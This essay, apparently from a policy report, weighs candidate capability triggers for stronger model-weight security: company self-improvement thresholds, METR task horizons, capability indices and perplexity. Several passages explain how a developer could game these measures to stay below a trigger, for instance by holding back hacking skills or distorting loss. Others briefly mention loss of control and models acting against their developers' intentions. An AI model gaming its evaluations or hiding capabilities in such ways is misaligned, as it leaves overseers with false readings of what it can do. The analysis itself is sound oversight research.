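Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets two tests, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

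The cost limit suits a company deciding whether to replace its staff better than a state deciding whether to steal a model. A government that can't hire leading AI researchers at any salary might be willing to run a model that does their work at ten times what they cost in San Francisco, so a model could be worth stealing even if it is too expensive to pass the replacement test.

The July revision also covers the case where AI tools keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because the overall rate hasn't changed and the trend might simply continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

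That choice is defensible for an alarm about runaway progress, but it is poorly suited to deciding when to protect a model from theft. A thief gains the difference between having the model and not having it. In the example, a rival who stole the model could also do research twice as fast as it could without the model, yet the acceleration test would never have triggered protection.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

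Anthropic gives an example of what doubled progress means. In a normal year, suppose that developers use three times as much compute as the year before and that their methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubled progress means two normal years' growth in one. Because growth multiplies, the result is 81-fold rather than 18-fold:

9 × 9 = 81

This also shows why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Automating research doesn't immediately build more chips, so suppose compute still triples during the year. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. That normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers would have to improve methods three times as fast as usual. At twice the usual speed, methods would become nine times as efficient and the total would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half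 of normal progress.

Even that assumes that twice as much research effort produces results twice as fast. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs may not double the rate of progress, since people may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. Suppose that the pace at which methods improve rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would then make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast, and the year would bring 1.2 normal years of progress. For methods to improve three times as fast, researchers would have to be nine times as productive. A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its staff's output and still be far from Anthropic's threshold.

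### The thresholds at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI each have a lower and a higher threshold. Google's thresholds date from April 2026, and OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

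| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Speed-up named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | 2 times |
| Google, April 2026 | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | None |
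| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times |

The three companies set very different conditions for acting. In Anthropic's example, a full year of progress at five times the normal rate would increase effective compute about 59,000-fold (9^5), compared with 81-fold for doubled progress. OpenAI measures speed by the time between generations, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. Because a company largely decides for itself what counts as a generation, this measure would be easier to game than one based on a fixed set of tests.

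Google doesn't say how much acceleration is substantial. The phrase "any team" in its higher threshold could also mean either at least one team or every team. A model might replace a team that tunes software for chips years before it could replace one that invents new training methods. If the phrase means every team, Google's threshold is close to Anthropic's replacement test, apart from the cost limit.

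OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" criterion has a similar problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, points out that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what more a model must do to qualify. It also argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed the line, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing.

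The measures differ in how early they can trigger protection. Google's lower threshold depends on what developers have already done with a model. OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator. In its example, a new generation takes four weeks to build, so the company would build about three more during the three months of confirmation. Each would presumably be more valuable than the last, and a thief could take any of them in that time. Anthropic can act on progress it expects, which is better for security but depends more on the company's own forecast.

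The companies' reasons differ too. OpenAI worries mainly that new risks, including loss of control of the AI, could appear faster than it can find them. An earlier version of Google's framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, described the danger as misuse of models that accelerate AI progress, leading to the spread of other powerful models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a change in the April 2026 version, which groups AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google still recommends stronger security at the higher threshold, but none of the three companies designed its thresholds only to measure what a thief would gain.

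Developers are working toward these thresholds deliberately. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Security staff can therefore plan around the research department's schedule if they have access to it.

### Two thresholds from an international workshop

Clymer and colleagues' proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University and Fudan University helped write the paper, as did researchers from American and Canadian institutions, so the thresholds reflect more than the views of a few American companies.

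Their first threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A developer has crossed it if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. For example, if losing half the staff would cut output by 40 per cent, the developer crosses the threshold once losing the agents would cut output by more than that. The comparison is easy to understand, but no company will lay off half its researchers to test it.

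The second threshold more directly concerns what a stolen copy could become. AI agents cross it if they can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

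"Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time. Based on the rough estimate for late 2026, the limit would be about 6 × 10^29 operations. A leading company whose training compute grew fourfold a year would take more than three years to reach that limit. A model could therefore meet this definition and still be of little use to a thief without a vast number of chips, so the threshold is much better suited to assessing the risk of theft by the richest states than by a criminal group.

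Clymer and colleagues suggest several indicators of automation:

- how much code AI agents write by themselves
- how far agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks
- what technical staff say about how much the agents help

For the second threshold, they add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They decline to choose a single metric because a company can see that self-improvement has stopped but can't easily tell whether a slowing trend will continue. They describe both thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action.

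They recommend protection against well-resourced thieves only by the second threshold. This agrees with Anthropic's view in 2025 that theft was mainly a concern at the higher of its two levels. They warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waits until its agents can improve themselves this quickly will be far too late.

### Whether chips limit research

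Researchers spend part of their time thinking and writing code, and part waiting for experiments. Automation can shorten the thinking and coding, but experiments still need chips. Suppose experiments take up 60 per cent of the time on a project. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would take 60 per cent as long as before, making it about 1.7 times as fast. For automation to double the pace, thinking and coding would have to take up at least half the time.

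If chips are the main limit, a model could replace a company's entire research staff without causing anything like an explosion in progress. Clymer and colleagues accept that developers may never cross the second threshold, because software alone may not bring rapid, cheap improvement.

The main reply is that the 60 per cent is not fixed. Better researchers choose better experiments, find bugs before a run wastes a week of computing, and learn more from small tests. If methods also become three times as efficient, a developer can train three times as many experimental models of the same quality on the same chips. The size of these gains is uncertain because some results appear only in large models, and a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

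The objection weakens some thresholds more than others. Anthropic's acceleration test measures progress itself, so if a shortage of chips holds research back, progress won't double and the company won't cross that threshold. Anthropic's replacement test and Google's higher threshold concern what models can do in place of people, so a developer could cross either one while progress hardly changed.

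It is less clear that this favours the acceleration test when the concern is theft, because the owner and the thief may be short of different things. A company with brilliant researchers but too few chips gains little from automating the researchers, while a state with large data centres but few leading AI scientists would gain much more from the same model, which supplies the expertise it lacks. The owner's rate of progress can therefore understate what its model would be worth to a rival, and the replacement test is more likely to catch such a case. A state with many good researchers but few chips would gain least.

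### From AI research to weapons and industry

Skill at AI research also might not carry over to other work, so a model could be excellent at improving training methods but mediocre at metallurgy. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a model can often test an idea within hours. Designing a jet engine requires building and testing parts, and much of the relevant data is secret.

Defenders of the trigger can grant this and still argue that the stolen model only has to help produce a successor that is good at metallurgy. This argument works well for skills that models can learn from public text or by practising on computers, such as programming, mathematics and much of intelligence analysis. It is weaker where progress depends on physical experiments, because better learning methods reduce the amount of data a model needs but can't supply measurements that nobody has taken. For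 military work, though, a state may be better placed than the company it robbed, because it may have its own weapons laboratories and decades of secret test results with which to train the successor.

Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI as fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power. For now, it tests only AI research. One reason it gives is that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. The other is that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

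Ease of assessment is a good practical reason, since Anthropic employs AI researchers and can observe how much its models help them, but has no weapons laboratory where it could do the same. The second reason depends on every step of the argument, including the steps about the thief's supply of chips and the transfer of skills from one field to another. If every step is correct, a test of AI research ability identifies dangerous models early. Otherwise, the test could miss a model that greatly speeds up weapons research but is only average at improving AI, and a foreign government would want that model for its immediate uses.

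Anthropic allows that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding protection attached.

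## Length of tasks a model can complete as the trigger

One candidate for an easier measure is the task horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. A model's task horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of the results as evidence that AI may soon replace many office workers.

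### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. It takes eight hours to rewrite a program that tests financial trades so that it runs much faster on graphics chips, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

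To get these times, the researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks under the same conditions as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length. Each of 13 models then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

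The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The fit finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

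horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15, which implies a β of about 1. With that value, the formula gives

59 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 59 × 0.25 ≈ 15 minutes

The same curve gives the model an 11 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task. It would put the 99 per cent horizon at only 36 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

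A model's horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model takes. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (212 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Among models from 2024 alone, the doubling time appeared to be three to four months, but there were too few models to be sure.

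In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. On the enlarged suite, the long-run doubling time was 196 days, and for models since 2023 it was about 131 days.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
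| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original study, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5. The figure for Astra comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

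### Why a horizon might make a good trigger

A board member or a minister can picture a month of an engineer's work much more easily than 10^26 operations. Task length also has some connection to value. Kwa and colleagues observe that one-minute tasks are fragments of a job, that the shortest tasks that could be paid projects on their own take about an hour, and that eight-hour tasks are valuable pieces of software. They attribute longer horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use. Those abilities should be useful well beyond programming. They should also appeal to a state considering theft, because it could not supervise each copy if it ran thousands of them.

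The trend also gives some warning. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The trend is steadier than the individual horizons because a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon.

Even so, a planner needs to know which doubling time to use. Suppose a policy requires SL4 once a model has a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings still to come is

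log₂(167 / current horizon in hours)

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Crossing if horizons double every seven months | Crossing if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes, February 2025 | 7.4 | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | Early 2028 | July 2027 |

A security team that planned in early 2025 around the published seven-month trend would have expected 22 more months before the trigger than the faster pace allows. The difference matters even more for deciding when to start work. If SL4 takes two years to build, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in that time, so the team has to start when the horizon is 2.6 hours. With seven-month doublings, it could wait until about 15 hours. On the faster trend, the team would have had to start soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

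Forecasters close to the data have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of a working week in November would be close to the top of her January range.

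### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

The clearest use of task length in a security policy came before METR published its method. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a checkpoint for models that could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on safeguards, but would not automatically have to strengthen security. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard (its own label, not a RAND level) in place or nearly so by then. That standard did not cover the most capable state attackers, so even this trigger was not meant to lead directly to SL4 or SL5.

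No important decision ended up depending on the checkpoint. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because of concern about biological and similar weapons. By METR's measure, the length of tasks the best models could complete then rose from just over two hours in August 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, from the bottom of Anthropic's range to beyond the top. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, which tests for replacement and acceleration, has no condition about task length.

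A range of two to eight hours covers only two doublings, which is enough to prompt more testing but not to build a new data centre.

### Too few long tasks

The January suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise for Opus 4.6, for which Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An auditor could not have told whether the model had passed a threshold of 8, 16 or 40 hours.

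Small choices by the analyst also matter at this end of the scale. In a March review of its own statistics, METR (2026) recalculated horizons using only its private tasks, roughly 85 per cent of the total. Most models' 50 per cent horizons changed little, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it below an eight-hour threshold. Almost all the difference came from a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of problem.

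Replacing Opus 4.6's scores on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the scores had only improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. A developer could therefore make its model more reliable on short tasks and, by doing so, bring it below a ten-hour trigger.

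The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is very expensive. The original study collected 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cover only 15 tries at a month-long task, and many tries fail. The November update relies on estimates for its very long tasks. In its March review, METR found that 80 per cent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 40 hours could plausibly take from 10 hours to 160, nearly a working month. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, unless the estimators tend to err in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculates that a shared error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that would move the date when a model crosses a threshold by nearly five months.

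A policy can allow for this uncertainty by applying the trigger to the upper end of the confidence interval. With a 40-hour trigger, Opus 4.6 would have needed protection in February 2026, about nine months before METR reported a horizon of a working week. This rule would cause false alarms, but it would give developers a reason to pay for better measurement, since a narrower interval could delay the cost of SL4.

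METR now relies on evidence other than task length for the strongest models. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", it relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be sound, but a regulator could not reproduce it from a task-length measurement alone. METR also doesn't promise to test every notable model, and a full measurement typically takes at least one or two weeks.

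### What a software horizon leaves out

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a thousandfold, a model with a 40-hour horizon in its best field would have a 2.4-minute horizon in its worst. A policy threshold of "a one-month horizon" is therefore very vague unless the policy names the field.

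Software is still a sensible field to watch because it includes hacking and much of AI research, both of which a rival state would want. If another field has a horizon 64 times shorter but improves at the same rate, it will reach today's software horizon in six doublings, or two years at the recent pace. The software horizon could then give early warning for that field, if the trends stay parallel.

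A model's horizon also depends on the mix of software tasks in the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay, points out that the original suite had very few tasks that take a few hours and that many of those were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. A developer trying to avoid a security trigger could instead lower the horizon by holding back the model's hacking skills, which it might also have good safety reasons to do, without making the model less useful for designing chips.

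Successive doublings in task length also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a bigger problem for the early history of the trend than for a trigger set at a week or a month, because difficulty rises more regularly beyond 30 minutes. But there are too few very long tasks to be confident that this regularity continues.

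Task length also does not measure how many tasks a model can complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which is right for measuring difficulty. But an intelligence agency with a million intercepted documents might gain more from a model that reliably handles ten-minute jobs than from one that sometimes finishes a month-long project.

### Half the time, on tidy tasks

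The success rate a trigger requires makes a large difference to when it is met. METR's figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. If that ratio held, a trigger requiring a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success would be met 3.3 doublings later than one at 50 per cent, or about 13 months at the recent pace. Part of the gap comes from the choice of fitted curve, since reasonable alternatives lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

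Whether a 50 per cent success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. A hacker who can try again loses little from a failed attempt, whereas an engineer can't put half-working software in a missile. Retrying also helps only on some tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore let it complete about two thirds of these tasks.

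Most real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Each extra point reduced the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. Success on the messier tasks rose about as fast over time as on the cleaner ones, which supports using the trend, but none of the tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper, which would score between 9 and 15.

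The November update tested that kind of work more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

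Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing horizons at 80 per cent success with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their models' work inside the companies. For the same models, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes when calculated from OpenAI's data and nine from Google's.

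The benchmark side of this comparison is uncertain, because Naam converts scores on a composite index into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. The gap may also depend on whose working time is measured. In Kwa and colleagues' test of real software problems from METR's own projects, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their experienced staff would take, that alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap.

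A stolen model used in a weapons laboratory would also lack information about the laboratory's code, equipment and past mistakes, so its METR horizon would probably overstate its usefulness there. Breaking into a foreign network is much closer to the tasks METR measures, because the work happens on computers, the attacker can usually tell whether the attack succeeded, and human hackers also start without inside knowledge of the target.

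## Composite capability indices as the trigger

A composite capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. It can cover science, office work and general knowledge as well as software, whereas task horizons are measured almost entirely on software tasks. The index therefore comes closer to measuring the broad ability that would make a model worth stealing.

### Averaging test scores

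The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes one of the best known. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4's score in each category.

| Category | One of its tests | Mistral Large 4's score |
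|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Business projects set over several simulated weeks | 40.6 |
| Coding | Changes to open-source software | 18.9 |
| Science | Hard physics problems | 13.0 |
| General | 3,000 factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 31.7 |

The index is the average of the four:

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 ≈ 26

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A plain average is only fair if every model takes the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, uses a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the approach, which estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

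expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

For example, suppose that two models take three tests between them, and that every test has a slope of 0.1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average |
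|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 38% | Not taken | 55.5% |
| Model B | Not taken | 62% | 27% | 44.5% |

Rearranging the formula shows how far each model is above or below each test, where p is the score:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Model A's 73 per cent on Test 1 puts it 10 points above that test, because ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1 is about 10. Its 38 per cent on Test 2 puts it 5 points below that test. Model B is 5 points above Test 2 and 10 points below Test 3. Both models took Test 2, so B must be 10 points more capable than A. If A is at 140 on the scale, B is at 150 and Tests 1, 2 and 3 are at 130, 145 and 160.

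Model B is therefore stronger, and its plain average is lower only because it took harder tests. For the tests that the models skipped, the formula predicts scores of 88 per cent for B on Test 1 and 12 per cent for A on Test 3.

Epoch AI estimates the slopes from the data too, and they vary a lot. Two of its tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, are equally difficult, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

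### Measuring models against an educated adult

Neither index compares a model with a person. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models out of 10 on each of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used account of human mental abilities. A total score of 100 per cent would be AGI.

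| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

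Both models are now old, but their scores show why this scale would make a poor security trigger. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved important new theorems would score no higher there, although a foreign government would want it much more. A model that had full marks in everything else but could not store long-term memories would score 90 per cent, so a policy that required SL4 at 95 per cent would not protect it.

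An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind covers higher levels of capability. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares AI with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as half of them, an "expert" one as well as 90 per cent, a "virtuoso" one as well as 99 per cent, and a "superhuman" one better than everyone. The paper rates general and narrow systems separately. Its expert level for general systems is close to what policies mean by near-general capability, but the paper includes no set of tests, so two assessors could easily put the same model at different levels.

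### The case for an index

An index lasts longer than any single test because harder tests can be added as the old ones stop being useful. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. Epoch AI finds that tests typically reach this stage within one to three years. A trigger tied to one test could therefore stop being useful before a developer had finished building the protection.

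The trend in the ECI is also steady enough to plan around. Since September 2024 the best models' scores have risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If a policy set SL4 at 20 points above today's best model, a developer at the frontier could expect about 17 months' warning:

20 / 14 ≈ 1.4 years

A sudden acceleration would shorten that. Ho and colleagues note that their method can detect one, which would be useful if automated AI research started to speed up progress.

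Epoch AI's estimates are also fairly precise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 model a score of 147, with a 90 per cent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that interval covers less than three months of progress, whereas METR's interval for the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than a year. But Epoch AI's interval accounts only for noise in the test results, and not for the possibility that the tests fail to measure what a thief would want.

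An index could also catch valuable models that a compute threshold misses. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (reported in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). On those figures, some of the world's best models fall below California's threshold and used less than a sixtieth of the compute that the extrapolation from Grok-3 suggests for the largest runs. Outsiders' estimates of compute can evidently be very wrong, but anyone with access to a model can test its capabilities.

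That access is easy to get for a released model. Artificial Analysis publishes its index weightings, prompts and time limits, so an auditor could repeat much of the work. But the models most worth stealing may not be public yet. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese) describes charts from Anthropic that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A public index can't cover such a model unless the developer lets outsiders test it.

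### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued publicly about which measure to use for limits on AI capability. They were debating the pace of development, not the security of weights, but a security trigger also needs a measure of general capability, and both companies published internal data that help to compare the candidate measures.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate perplexity, a tester records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for a text of four tokens. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, 1/256, and the perplexity is

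256^(1/4) = 4

The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which raises the probability of the text to 1/64 and lowers the perplexity to about 2.8. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

Pachocki chose this measure because, in his view, modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large amount of text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points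 out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers kept to it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

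| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

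Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), developers could change training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This drawback is very important for pacing AI development but much less so for preventing the theft of model weights.

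Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the test text and how the model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2^260. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(260/130), or 4. If the other divides it into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(260/100), or about 6, although the two predict the passage equally well. A regulator could remove this difference by measuring loss per character on its own secret text, but Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning would remain.

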